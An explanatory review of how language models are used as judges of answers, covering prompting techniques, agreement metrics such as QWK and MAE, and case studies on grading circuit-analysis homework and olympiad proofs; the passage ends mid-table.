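# Multi-step prompting, added context and targeted hints for language models that judge answers: what they improve and where they fail

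## How a language model judges answers, and how its errors are measured

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a prompt. When the prompt asks it to evaluate an answer, the model acts as a judge, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Teachers try these judges on homework and essays, researchers on mathematical proofs, and AI developers on the output of other models, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) trace the practice to two evaluation projects from 2023, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and call it the dominant way of evaluating language models.

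When a language model makes errors in judging answers, one can train a better model or pay people to check the verdicts, but the cheapest remedy is to change the prompt by having the judge work in stages, giving it more material about the problem, or warning it about a mistake it has made before. Whether this helps depends on what caused the error and on how one counts errors, which differs a good deal between studies. Most studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so each number should appear with the name of the model tested.

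### What the judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains at least a question and an answer. It can also include a rubric, which describes in general terms what each score means; a reference answer, which an expert has accepted as correct; or a marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on a particular problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models grade proofs from 0 to 7. Their "Blind" judge received only the problem and the proof, while their "Full" judge also received a reference solution and a marking scheme. For one problem about the digits of a number in base 2n, the scheme gave one point for an initial closed-form expression for each digit.

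A judge's simplest output is a verdict of correct or incorrect. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the model gives this verdict after writing out its reasoning (a "chain of thought"). A judge can also return a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a step-by-step analysis followed by a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one. In a newer format, described in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge answers yes or no on each of several criteria instead of giving an overall impression.

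Results from different formats can't be compared directly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found higher agreement with experts for pairwise comparison than for single verdicts, but every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, which makes the choice easier. Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. The standard precaution is to run each pair in both orders. Krumdick and colleagues count a pair as a tie if the choice changes.

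### Three ways to change the prompt

In multi-step prompting, the judge evaluates an answer in stages, within one call to the model or over several. The prompt for one stage might read: "Check only the units in this solution. Ignore the method and the final answer." Other stages check the method and the final answer, and the last stage combines the findings.

Context augmentation adds material about the problem, such as a reference answer, a marking scheme, retrieved documents or answers that a human has graded. For a physics exercise, the added text could be as short as "The diagram shows a 12-volt source across a 6-ohm resistor. Reference answer: 2 amperes."

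A targeted hint is an instruction to avoid one specific error that the judge has been seen to make. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined targeted hints with multi-step prompting and added context. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o this hint: "Rounding errors in the calculation process should not be treated as calculation errors."

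### Why a judge goes wrong

A wrong verdict can have at least four causes, and a prompt that removes one of them may leave the others untouched.

The judge may be unable to solve the problem it is judging answers to. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a correct reference agreed closely with experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. Giving the judge a correct reference answer should help, since comparing two answers usually takes less skill than finding one. Multi-step prompting may also help if the model can do in stages what it cannot do in one pass.

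A judge may lack the information it needs. Circuit exercises often put much of the information in a drawing, so a judge that receives only the text has to guess the rest, even if it is good at physics. A judge's knowledge can also be out of date. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a model trained before the latest guidelines may prefer an answer that follows the old ones. Added context can supply missing facts that more reasoning cannot.

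A judge may understand an answer and have all the information it needs, yet apply a different standard from the expert's. It may mark more harshly or more leniently, or reward different things. In the circuit-analysis study, GPT-4o called a solution incomplete because it lacked step-by-step explanations that the human graders did not require. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, though the models' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. The standard can also change when a provider replaces a model. One version change shifted the scores by 133 points. Marking schemes and targeted hints address this kind of error by stating the expert's standard in words.

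Finally, a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt from run to run, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging several runs or taking a majority vote reduces this variation but does not bring the judge closer to the expert's standard. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made results stable but not more accurate. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts but still had a marked position bias.

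The cause of a single wrong verdict is often hard to identify. A judge that rejects 16/6 when the reference answer is 8/3 may have made an arithmetic error, or it may be requiring fractions in lowest terms. A hint that both forms are acceptable should remove that requirement, but it is less certain to fix an arithmetic error.

### Measuring the errors of verdicts

When a judge labels answers as correct or incorrect, its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. Accuracy does not distinguish false alarms, where the judge reports an error in a correct answer, from misses, where it accepts a wrong one. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers in which the judge reports an error, and the miss rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

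Accuracy alone can make a poor judge look good. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90% and no false alarms, but a miss rate of 100%. Lu and colleagues therefore also compute a "verifier gain", which is the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts minus the share among all answers. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Studies use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. For Lu and colleagues, "positive" means that the judge accepted the answer, so their false positive is a miss (a wrong answer accepted) and their false negative is a false alarm (a correct answer rejected). In studies that treat detecting an error as the positive result, a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss.

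Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues found a larger drop on MT-Bench, where judges with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Ties probably explain part of that drop, because their agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called a draw.

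### Measuring the errors of scores

Scores need other measures, because being one point off is better than being five points off. Take five proofs on a scale from 0 to 7:

| Proof | Expert | Judge | Judge minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Exact match is the share of identical scores, here two of five, or 40%. Within-one-point agreement also counts scores that are one point apart, and comes to 80%. The tolerance has to suit the scale. For British undergraduate work marked on a scale of about 100, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) allows a difference of three marks either way. It also counts how often the two marks fall in the same degree class.

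The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two scores, which here is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8 points. Dividing it by the length of the scale, 7 points, gives a normalized MAE of about 0.11, which is comparable across scales. Bias is the same average with the signs kept, so a positive bias means that the judge is too lenient. Here the bias is +0.8, equal to the MAE only because every error in the table goes in the same direction. If the judge had given proof B a 4 instead of a 6, the MAE would still be 0.8, but the bias would fall to +0.4. A judge with zero bias can still be badly wrong on every answer, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low.

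Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) applies the idea of chance correction to ordered scores. According to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, it is the most common measure in essay scoring. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point error costs four times as much as a one-point error:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference observed}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

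In the example, the observed average squared difference is (0 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 1.2. To get the chance value, we pair every expert score with every judge score. These 25 pairs have an average squared difference of 12, so the QWK is 1 − 1.2/12 = 0.90. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the graders agree less than expected by chance.

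The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of scores is higher, at 0.97, because it is unaffected when a judge is uniformly too generous. This is also why Sunkavalli's essay judges could correlate about equally well with human scores and still give very different marks. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) approximates QWK as the correlation times a factor that equals 1 when both graders have the same average and spread, and is smaller otherwise. For the five proofs, the factor is about 0.93.

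QWK can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of summaries of legal reasoning. They matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and were never more than one point apart, yet the QWK was −0.11. This can happen when both graders give almost everything a 5 and their few 4s fall on different items, because chance alone would then produce nearly the same agreement. On a citation measure in the same paper, with values well spread over the scale, the QWK was 0.85. A low QWK alongside a high exact-match rate may therefore reflect the sample more than the grader, so it helps to check both.

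### Why human agreement sets the benchmark

All these measures treat the expert's score as correct, but experts disagree with one another. When two annotators independently graded the 48 proofs from Ospanov and colleagues, they gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. The MAE between their scores was 0.62 and the QWK was 0.76. A judge with an exact match of 58% on those proofs would therefore agree with an expert about as often as a second expert does. Ospanov and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from educational testing that automated scoring is acceptable at a QWK of 0.70 or higher, and add that other fields may need a higher threshold.

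The comparison works best when the humans and the judge grade the same answers. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of how much stored conversation a chat assistant needs to answer questions, two people regraded a random sample of answers. They agreed with each other on 92.7% of them, and with the automated judge on 92.9% and 90.6%. On that sample, the judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* had only one mark for each piece of work and took its human benchmark from other publications. This is weaker evidence because the markers in those publications graded different work.

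Uto shows that a judge can nevertheless agree with the official scores more closely than two humans agree with each other. Uto models a human score as the true score plus a random error, and the official score as the average of two human scores. Averaging cancels some of the error, so the official score is a more accurate target than one human's score. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the averaged scores that comes from real differences in quality, the best attainable QWK is about $\sqrt{\rho}$. Uto simulated 1,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. With a typical human error of two points, the two humans reached a QWK of 0.68 with each other. Against their average, a judge exactly as noisy as one human would reach 0.75, and a perfect judge 0.90. A judge at 0.72 would therefore exceed human agreement while being less reliable than a single human.

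The model assumes that human errors are random and independent. If both experts tend to miss the same kind of problem, averaging their judgments will not remove the error, and a judge that detects such a problem is scored lower for it.

Measured error rates also depend on which cases are tested. Krumdick and colleagues had three financial professionals or other annotators check each answer, and all three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers excluded the 14% without a clear majority when they tested the judges. This is reasonable, because those answers had no reference verdict to compare with the judges' verdicts, but it means the results describe the clearer cases.

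### How errors compound

Many evaluations consist of several judgments. The circuit-analysis study counts a response as correct only if GPT-4o assessed every aspect of the student's solution correctly. If each of $k$ judgments is right with probability $p$, and they are independent, all of them are right with probability

$$p^k$$

If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of five aspects of a response, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy on each. Accuracy figures for the same judge can therefore differ widely between two studies if one figure is for single aspects and the other is for whole responses.

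Errors are rarely fully independent. If they cluster on the same few difficult answers, the share of wholly correct evaluations rises above 77% and can reach 95%, when all five judgments fail together or not at all. If no two errors fall on the same answer, the share drops to 75%. The same formula applies to a multi-step prompt in which each stage depends on the one before, so every added stage has to improve the judging by more than its own errors worsen it.

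## A case with all three methods: grading circuit-analysis homework

Chen and colleagues combined multi-step prompting, added context and targeted hints in one system for grading homework in circuit analysis, the introductory engineering course on voltages and currents. With the new prompts, the share of GPT-4o's assessments that were right in every aspect rose from 74.71% to 97.70%. The retest probably overstates how well the system would do on new homework, because it covered only the easier topics and almost certainly reused solutions that the researchers had studied before writing the hints.

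### The earlier benchmark

The system grew out of a test of three models. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis*, collected 283 handwritten solutions by 37 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology to 119 textbook problems. GPT-4o misread handwriting and circuit diagrams, so the researchers converted the solutions to LaTeX, a text format for formulas, and proofread them by hand. The judge received the student's solution, the official solution and a short summary of the correct final answer, but no diagrams or problem statements.

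Each model judged five aspects of a solution in response to a single prompt: whether the solution was complete, whether the method, final answer and units were right, and whether there were arithmetic errors. The first author, who had graded the same students as a teaching assistant, read every response and classed each of the five judgments as correct, partially correct or incorrect, counting partially correct ones as wrong. On average, GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) was right on 88.55% of judgments, Llama 3 70B on 85.08% and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 51.66%.

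GPT-4o and Llama 3 were the two better judges, and GPT-4o was the stricter. Most students finish their homework and use a valid method, so Llama 3's leniency helped it score slightly higher on those two aspects. But students often leave out units, and on that aspect GPT-4o scored 90.46% and Llama 3 72.07%.

In nearly all the GPT-4o errors that the researchers printed, the model marked correct work as wrong. It corrected one student's cost from 26.4 cents to $0.264. It rejected −16/6 ohms because the official answer was −8/3, and an amplitude of √74 because the official solution had 8.602. It rejected −3 sin(2t + 30°) where the official solution had 3 cos(2t + 120°), even though it then derived one from the other in its explanation. It also faulted a student for finding a resistance by a different, valid method.

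To prevent some of these errors, the prompt for this benchmark already included notes that rounding errors are not calculation errors and that a decimal and the equivalent fraction are both acceptable. GPT-4o still rejected a current of 0.33 amperes because the official answer was 1/3. It accepted 0.333 in another student's solution to the same problem, with only a comment that 1/3 would match more precisely. Chen and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the randomness of the model's output.

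They also tried GPT-4o without an official solution, on a worked problem where they had inserted a sign error that changed the current from the correct 0.85 amperes to 1.61. GPT-4o derived the correct equation, but then judged the student's incorrect version to be correct and used it to get 1.45 amperes. Partly because of this failure, they included the official solution in the benchmark's grading prompt.

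### The improved pipeline

In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues replaced the single prompt with four because GPT-4o tended to lose focus when it had to consider everything at once. The first prompt covers both the final answer and the arithmetic, since a correct answer usually means the arithmetic was right too. The other three cover completeness, method and units. A last step condenses the four assessments into a summary, so that a student with a correct solution does not have to read them all.

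Each of the four prompts contains the official solution and the student's solution, along with two new pieces of context. One is a short description of the problem, which puts the circuit diagram into words and names the quantities to find. The other is the general method that the problem calls for, such as mesh current analysis. The hints go only into the step they concern, which keeps each prompt short:

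| Step | What the hints tell GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Final answer and arithmetic | Check numbers and signs carefully, and do not excuse a wrong sign as a typo. Do not count rounding as a calculation error. Accept equivalent forms, such as scientific notation, decimals for fractions, unreduced fractions, radians for degrees, and expressions equal under a trigonometric identity. Put the terms of two differential equations in the same order before comparing them. |
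| Completeness | A solution is complete if it answers the question, whether or not the answer is right. |
| Method | A generally correct method is enough. If the final answer is right, assume that the method was valid. If it is wrong, examine the method. |
| Units | Units may be left implicit in intermediate steps and in calculations with symbols. Convert both answers to the same unit before comparing them. |

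Many of the hints include an example, such as that 10/6 equals 5/3 or that 26.4 cents equals 0.264 dollars.

The solution with the 26.4 cents shows how the steps work together. The problem asks for a charge, a power and the cost of the energy used. The student answered 72,000 coulombs, 1,100 watts and 26.4 cents, and the official answers are 7.2 × 10⁴ coulombs, 1,100 watts and $0.264. In the first step, the hint about scientific notation should lead GPT-4o to accept the charge. In the second, it should find the solution complete because all three parts have an answer. In the third, it should accept the method because the answers are right. In the fourth, the hint that 26.4 cents equals 0.264 dollars should lead it to accept the cost.

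In the retest, GPT-4o stopped objecting to the cents, but it now told the student that the calculation used 12 cents per kilowatt-hour "instead of the given rate". The student had correctly found an energy use of 2.2 kilowatt-hours, and 2.2 × $0.12 is $0.264, so 12 cents is the rate behind the official answer. Chen and colleagues call this a general hallucination, meaning a false statement that the model made up. It could also be the same confusion between cents and dollars, appearing one line earlier. One drawback of giving each hint to only one step is that the hint about cents reaches the units step but not the step that compares final answers, where GPT-4o made the original error.

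### The two retests

The researchers first reran 13 of the 15 errors they had printed as examples, and counted 11 as repaired. One of the two exceptions is the cost problem. The other is an answer in symbols. With d standing for v₁ − v₂, the difference between two voltages, the student's answer came to

$$\frac{R_1 d + R_3 d}{R_2} + d$$

and the official solution was

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2 + R_3}{R_2}\,d$$

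The two expressions are equal. In the benchmark, GPT-4o had combined the first two terms correctly but had not seen that the remaining d equals R₂d/R₂, which supplies the missing R₂. With the new prompts, it again told the student that the expression did not match. A hint can tell the model that equivalent forms are acceptable, but the model still has to do the algebra to recognize that these two are equivalent. The researchers attribute the failure to GPT-4o's limited ability with this kind of calculation.

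The count of 11 seems generous because it seems to include the −16/6 case as fixed. In that case, GPT-4o's new response told the student to double-check the division because it "should simplify to a different fraction". This is literally true, since −16/6 simplifies to −8/3, but a student would most likely take it to mean that the answer was wrong. Without this case, the count is 10 of 13. The 13 cases were also chosen because GPT-4o had got them wrong once. Its verdicts vary, so it might have got some of them right on a second try with the old prompt, but the researchers report no such rerun.

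The larger retest covered 87 solutions, 39 from chapters 1 and 2 of the textbook (basic quantities and circuit elements) and 48 from chapters 3 and 4 (circuits of resistors). GPT-4o judged every aspect correctly on 65 solutions with the old prompt and on 85 with the new ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of solutions judged fully correctly are about 65–83% with the old prompt and 92–99% with the new ones. They would be somewhat wider if they accounted for many solutions coming from the same students or answering the same problems.

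The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both sets of prompts were tested on the same solutions, and the new ones failed on only two. In the least favorable case, the old prompts had assessed both of those correctly, so the new prompts corrected 22 assessments and introduced 2 errors. If the two versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

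### Why the baseline is so low

A baseline of 74.71% looks odd next to the benchmark, where GPT-4o averaged 96.00% on the first of these topics and 89.52% on the second. The benchmark averages are for single aspects, whereas the retest requires every aspect to be right, so errors compound. The benchmark's own counts show how much difference this makes:

| Aspect | Errors, chapters 1–2 (40 solutions) | Errors, chapters 3–5 (63 solutions) | Correct overall |
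|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2 | 3 | 95.1% |
| Method | 0 | 5 | 95.1% |
| Final answer | 4 | 12 | 84.5% |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 12 | 86.4% |
| Units | 0 | 1 | 99.0% |

GPT-4o made 41 errors in 515 judgments, so it was right 92% of the time. If each error fell on a different solution, 41 of the 103 assessments would contain an error and only 60% would be entirely correct. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, they would all fall on the 16 solutions whose final answers GPT-4o misjudged, and 84% of assessments would be entirely correct. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 65%.

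The baseline of 74.71% lies between these limits, so the two studies are consistent. It is above the figure for independent errors, which suggests that the errors cluster. Clustering would make sense because a judge that wrongly rejects a final answer tends to look for a mistake that explains it. In the cost problem, for example, GPT-4o then told the student that the calculation should have used hours instead of seconds.

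The new pipeline also has a small advantage in the count because merging the final answer with the arithmetic leaves four judgments to get right instead of five.

### What produced the gain

Chen and colleagues changed the steps, the context and the hints together and never tested them separately. Testing every combination would take eight versions of the prompt. Running each version on the 87 solutions would produce about 700 assessments, and someone would have to read them all.

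The old prompt already included a note on rounding that matches the new pipeline's hint almost word for word, as well as a version of the warning about signs. The wording of the rounding hint therefore can't be the reason in the cases where GPT-4o stopped treating rounding as an error. The cause must be either another change, such as the shorter prompt, the worked examples next to the hint or the extra context, or random variation in the model's output. The hints about completeness and unit conversion were new, so they may have helped by themselves.

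Most of the hints also make the judge more lenient. This suits GPT-4o, whose known errors were nearly all false alarms, but it could also cause the model to miss more student mistakes. One student in the benchmark got the right answers to a problem on operational amplifiers (components used to build amplifying circuits) with an equation that wrongly assumed no current flows from the amplifier's output. GPT-4o flagged the equation under the old prompt, but it would probably accept it with the new hint, which is to assume the method is valid whenever the final answer is right.

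The retest shows no sign of this drawback, since only two assessments failed and the model can therefore have missed student errors in at most two solutions. But the researchers do not report how many of the 87 solutions contained a student error, and the retest did not cover chapter 6, which includes the amplifier problem.

The chapters they left out are mostly harder. In the benchmark, GPT-4o did worst on alternating-current circuits, where it averaged 77.93% and judged completeness and units correctly on only 68.97% of solutions. These problems involve complex numbers and trigonometric conversions, so a judge more often has to calculate whether two answers are equal. The new prompts did not always help with such calculations, as the symbolic example shows.

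### Whether the hints met new solutions

A fair test of the hints needs held-out data, meaning solutions that weren't used to write them. The 87 solutions almost certainly don't meet this condition. Chen and colleagues describe a single dataset of 283 solutions for both studies. It has 40 solutions from chapters 1 and 2, and the retest used 39 from those chapters.

The direct overlap with the printed errors is small. The benchmark's appendix labels its examples by problem, so all 13 of the rerun errors can be traced. Three come from chapters 1 and 2, none from chapters 3 and 4, and ten from later chapters. At least two of the three were among the 87, since only one solution from those chapters is missing. Some hints also use numbers from students' answers in the retested chapters, including the 26.4 cents, a time of 3,333.33 seconds and the current of 1/3 ampere. Leaving out these few solutions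 would hardly change the result.

The greater problem is that the first author had read GPT-4o's responses to all 283 solutions before the team wrote the hints. The hints therefore cover the kinds of error that occur in this dataset, including kinds that occur in the 87. New students and new problems would bring other kinds, and the study does not show how often. In one case, a student had swapped the labels of two currents, and GPT-4o mistook the swap for an arithmetic error. The researchers suggest specifying the labels in the problem statement, but they left this example out of the rerun, so the remedy remains untested.

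### Later work by the same group

In spring 2025, the group introduced a tutor based on GPT-4o, with the same four aspects and a summary, into a course. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, collected 66 responses from students after the first homework, which covered chapters 1 to 3. In 90.9% of them, students called the feedback helpful. One student reported errors in it, and another wrote that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it showed as correct. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because students who need feedback often can't tell when it is wrong. The researchers report that the tutor still made mistakes in rounding, unit conversion and arithmetic, all of which the hints had targeted.

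A later version ran in two courses in fall 2025. In *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Engineering Education*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 260 of its 27,242 exchanges with students by hand and found that it misjudged a student's answer in 14 of them (5.38%). Only 82 of the 260 were requests for feedback on a solution, and many of the others may have contained no answer to judge, so the error rate per judged answer is probably higher. Xie and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to language models' difficulty in checking numbers without outside tools, and they plan to let the tutor run Python code to verify calculations, which goes beyond changing the prompt.

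The group's largest test of grading used a newer model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, gathered 1,334 handwritten solutions from 29 students. GPT-5.1 graded 513 of them with a problem description, a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. The researchers compared its grades with an expert's at three levels of detail, and did the same for the course's graduate teaching assistant:

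| Agreement with the expert on | GPT-5.1, text proofread by experts | Teaching assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is any mistake | 89.47% | 83.63% |
| Which types of mistake | 78.36% | 82.46% |
| Types and points deducted | 74.46% | 81.29% |

The second row is the closest to the earlier study's "every aspect correct" count, but it is almost 20 points below that study's 97.70%, despite the newer model. The problems were harder because they included more advanced circuits. The standard was also stricter, because the judge's list of mistakes had to match the expert's. In the earlier study, a person read GPT-4o's comments and decided whether they were right. Even the teaching assistant matched the expert on types of mistake only 82% of the time, so the earlier study's more forgiving way of counting may account for some of its 97.70%.

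These figures also depend on accurate transcription. When GPT-5.1 transcribed the handwriting itself, 71.54% of its transcriptions contained at least one error, and agreement on points fell to 61.99%. With transcriptions by a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, agreement was 74.27%, almost as high as with the experts' text, so the manual proofreading that the earlier studies relied on may no longer be necessary with the best models.

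Sun and colleagues also tested something close to a targeted hint on new students. They summarized the transcription errors found in the first 513 solutions and gave GPT-5.1 the list, so that it could look for similar errors in 821 solutions by 18 other students. GPT-5.1 then regraded the solutions that had lost points and passed the doubtful cases to a teaching assistant. Agreement on points rose from 69.91% to 74.42% with transcriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 66.87% to 75.76% with those by GPT-5.1. Knowledge of past errors thus seems to carry over to new students, though both groups solved the same 62 problems. Some of the gain also came from the teaching assistant, who regraded 3.3% of solutions in the first case and 4.4% in the second.

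Someone still has to prepare the reference solutions and the descriptions of diagrams. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as labor-intensive and an obstacle to extending the tutor to other problems and subjects. The paper presents a solver that could write the solutions automatically. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, separate checks of the voltage and current sources in the diagram, and a circuit simulator that tests the result. A person steps in if Gemini's solution and the simulator's output repeatedly fail to match. On 83 problems from the course textbook, accuracy rose from 79.52% for Gemini alone to 97.59%. On 43 problems from a different textbook, it rose from 58.14% to 83.72%, so a judge would still receive seven wrong solutions as correct.

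## Giving the judge a reference answer and a marking scheme

A judge that receives only a question and an answer has to solve the problem before it can check the answer. With a reference answer, it can compare the two instead. A marking scheme adds how many points each part is worth, which even a perfect solution doesn't contain.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The scheme divides the 7 points among four steps:

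- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots

The scheme also caps the score at 5 if the last proof is flawed, and gives no points for merely stating a theorem. Another expert could reasonably value the last step at 3 points and the second at 1, so a judge without the scheme would have to guess the point values.

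### Comparing instead of solving

Early evidence for reference answers came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to 10 math questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 comparisons. When it had to reason before giving a verdict, it made this error in 6, and it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was reading. When it first solved the question without seeing the answers and then received its own solution as a reference, it made the error in 3.

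GPT-4 wrote this reference itself, so the prompt contained no outside information. The reference probably helped because GPT-4 solved the problem before a wrong answer could mislead it. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is convincing even with only 20 comparisons, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

A reference that the judge writes itself can help only if the judge can solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and therefore recommend references written by humans. In their tests, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B with good human references agreed more closely with the annotators than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by models.

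### How much each kind of context helps with proofs

Ma and colleagues measured the effects of the reference and the scheme separately. They collected 145 problems from six mathematics competitions between 2022 and 2025, and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. Experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the same proofs with no context, with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both:

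| Judge | MAE, no context | MAE, reference | MAE, scheme | MAE, both | Bias, scheme | Bias, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
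| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

For comparison, the experts' scores average about 2.4, so a judge that gave every proof a 0 would have an MAE of about 2.4. Without context, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did worse than that. Even with both kinds of context, GPT-4o did only slightly better.

The scheme helped every judge more than the reference did. By itself, it lowered the MAE by 0.6 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 for the reference. One reason may be that a scheme lists the steps of a correct proof and the marks each is worth, which amounts to a condensed version of much of the solution.

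Only o3 graded more accurately with both the reference answer and the marking scheme than with the scheme alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the reference to the scheme raised the MAE from 1.142 to 1.342. In the bias columns, all six judges became more generous when the reference was added, by an average of 0.3 to 0.8 points. This probably helped o3, which had been too harsh with the scheme alone, and hurt the four judges that were already too generous. GPT-5 went from slightly too harsh to slightly too generous, and its MAE hardly changed. It is unclear why the reference has this effect, but a judge given a complete proof may inadvertently fill in the gaps in an incomplete one.

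The differences between the last two MAE columns are small compared with their uncertainty. For o3, the 95% intervals are about ±0.14 points with the scheme alone and ±0.12 with both. But the shift toward more generous marks appears in all six models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why context helps

To find the source of the improvement, Ma and colleagues compared the scores o3 gave with no context to those it gave with both a reference answer and a marking scheme. Without context, o3 gave the higher score in more than 60% of cases, and it overrated weak proofs (0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average. It gave strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less than it did with context. Without a reference or a scheme, o3 seems to have had trouble telling how far a proof had progressed, and gave weak and strong proofs scores that were too similar.

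One proof for the Putnam competition relied on an inequality that fails for some values. With context, o3 identified the error and gave the proof 1 point, but without context it called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. The researchers read the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements and found that 80% had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental logical error.

Ma and colleagues also looked at whether o3 could solve the problems it was judging. On problems where its own proof had earned at most 2 points, o3 without context scored proofs 1.4 points too high. This fits the finding of Krumdick and colleagues, but the quality of the proofs could explain the same pattern, because all three models wrote mostly weak proofs for the problems that o3 can't solve.

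Context also helps judges score proofs that are plainly wrong. Two small models wrote proofs for 36 of the problems, and about 70% of these proofs deserved no points. With no context, GPT-4o's MAE on them was 3.93 points, and only 5.6% of its scores came within one point of the expert's. For o3, adding the reference answer and marking scheme lowered the MAE from 1.76 to 0.49.

These gains may understate the value of context on new problems. Of the 145 problems, 92 date from before o3's training cutoff, so some of their solutions may have been in its training data.

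The more accurate scores also helped choose between proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different judges to pick the best proof for each problem. Their final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of context and takes the median score of five runs. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points, while the best available proofs averaged 4.62. Proofs picked by an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, because that judge could not rank a complete proof above an adequate one.

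### Strict and flexible instructions

A judge with a marking scheme still needs instructions on how literally to apply it. Ma and colleagues gave three judges a reference answer and a marking scheme, and varied these instructions. The flexible version let the judge give equal credit for a valid alternative to a listed step, the strict version told it to penalize any departure from the scheme, and the minimal version mostly left the choice to the judge.

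| Judge | MAE, flexible | MAE, strict | MAE, minimal | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.04 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
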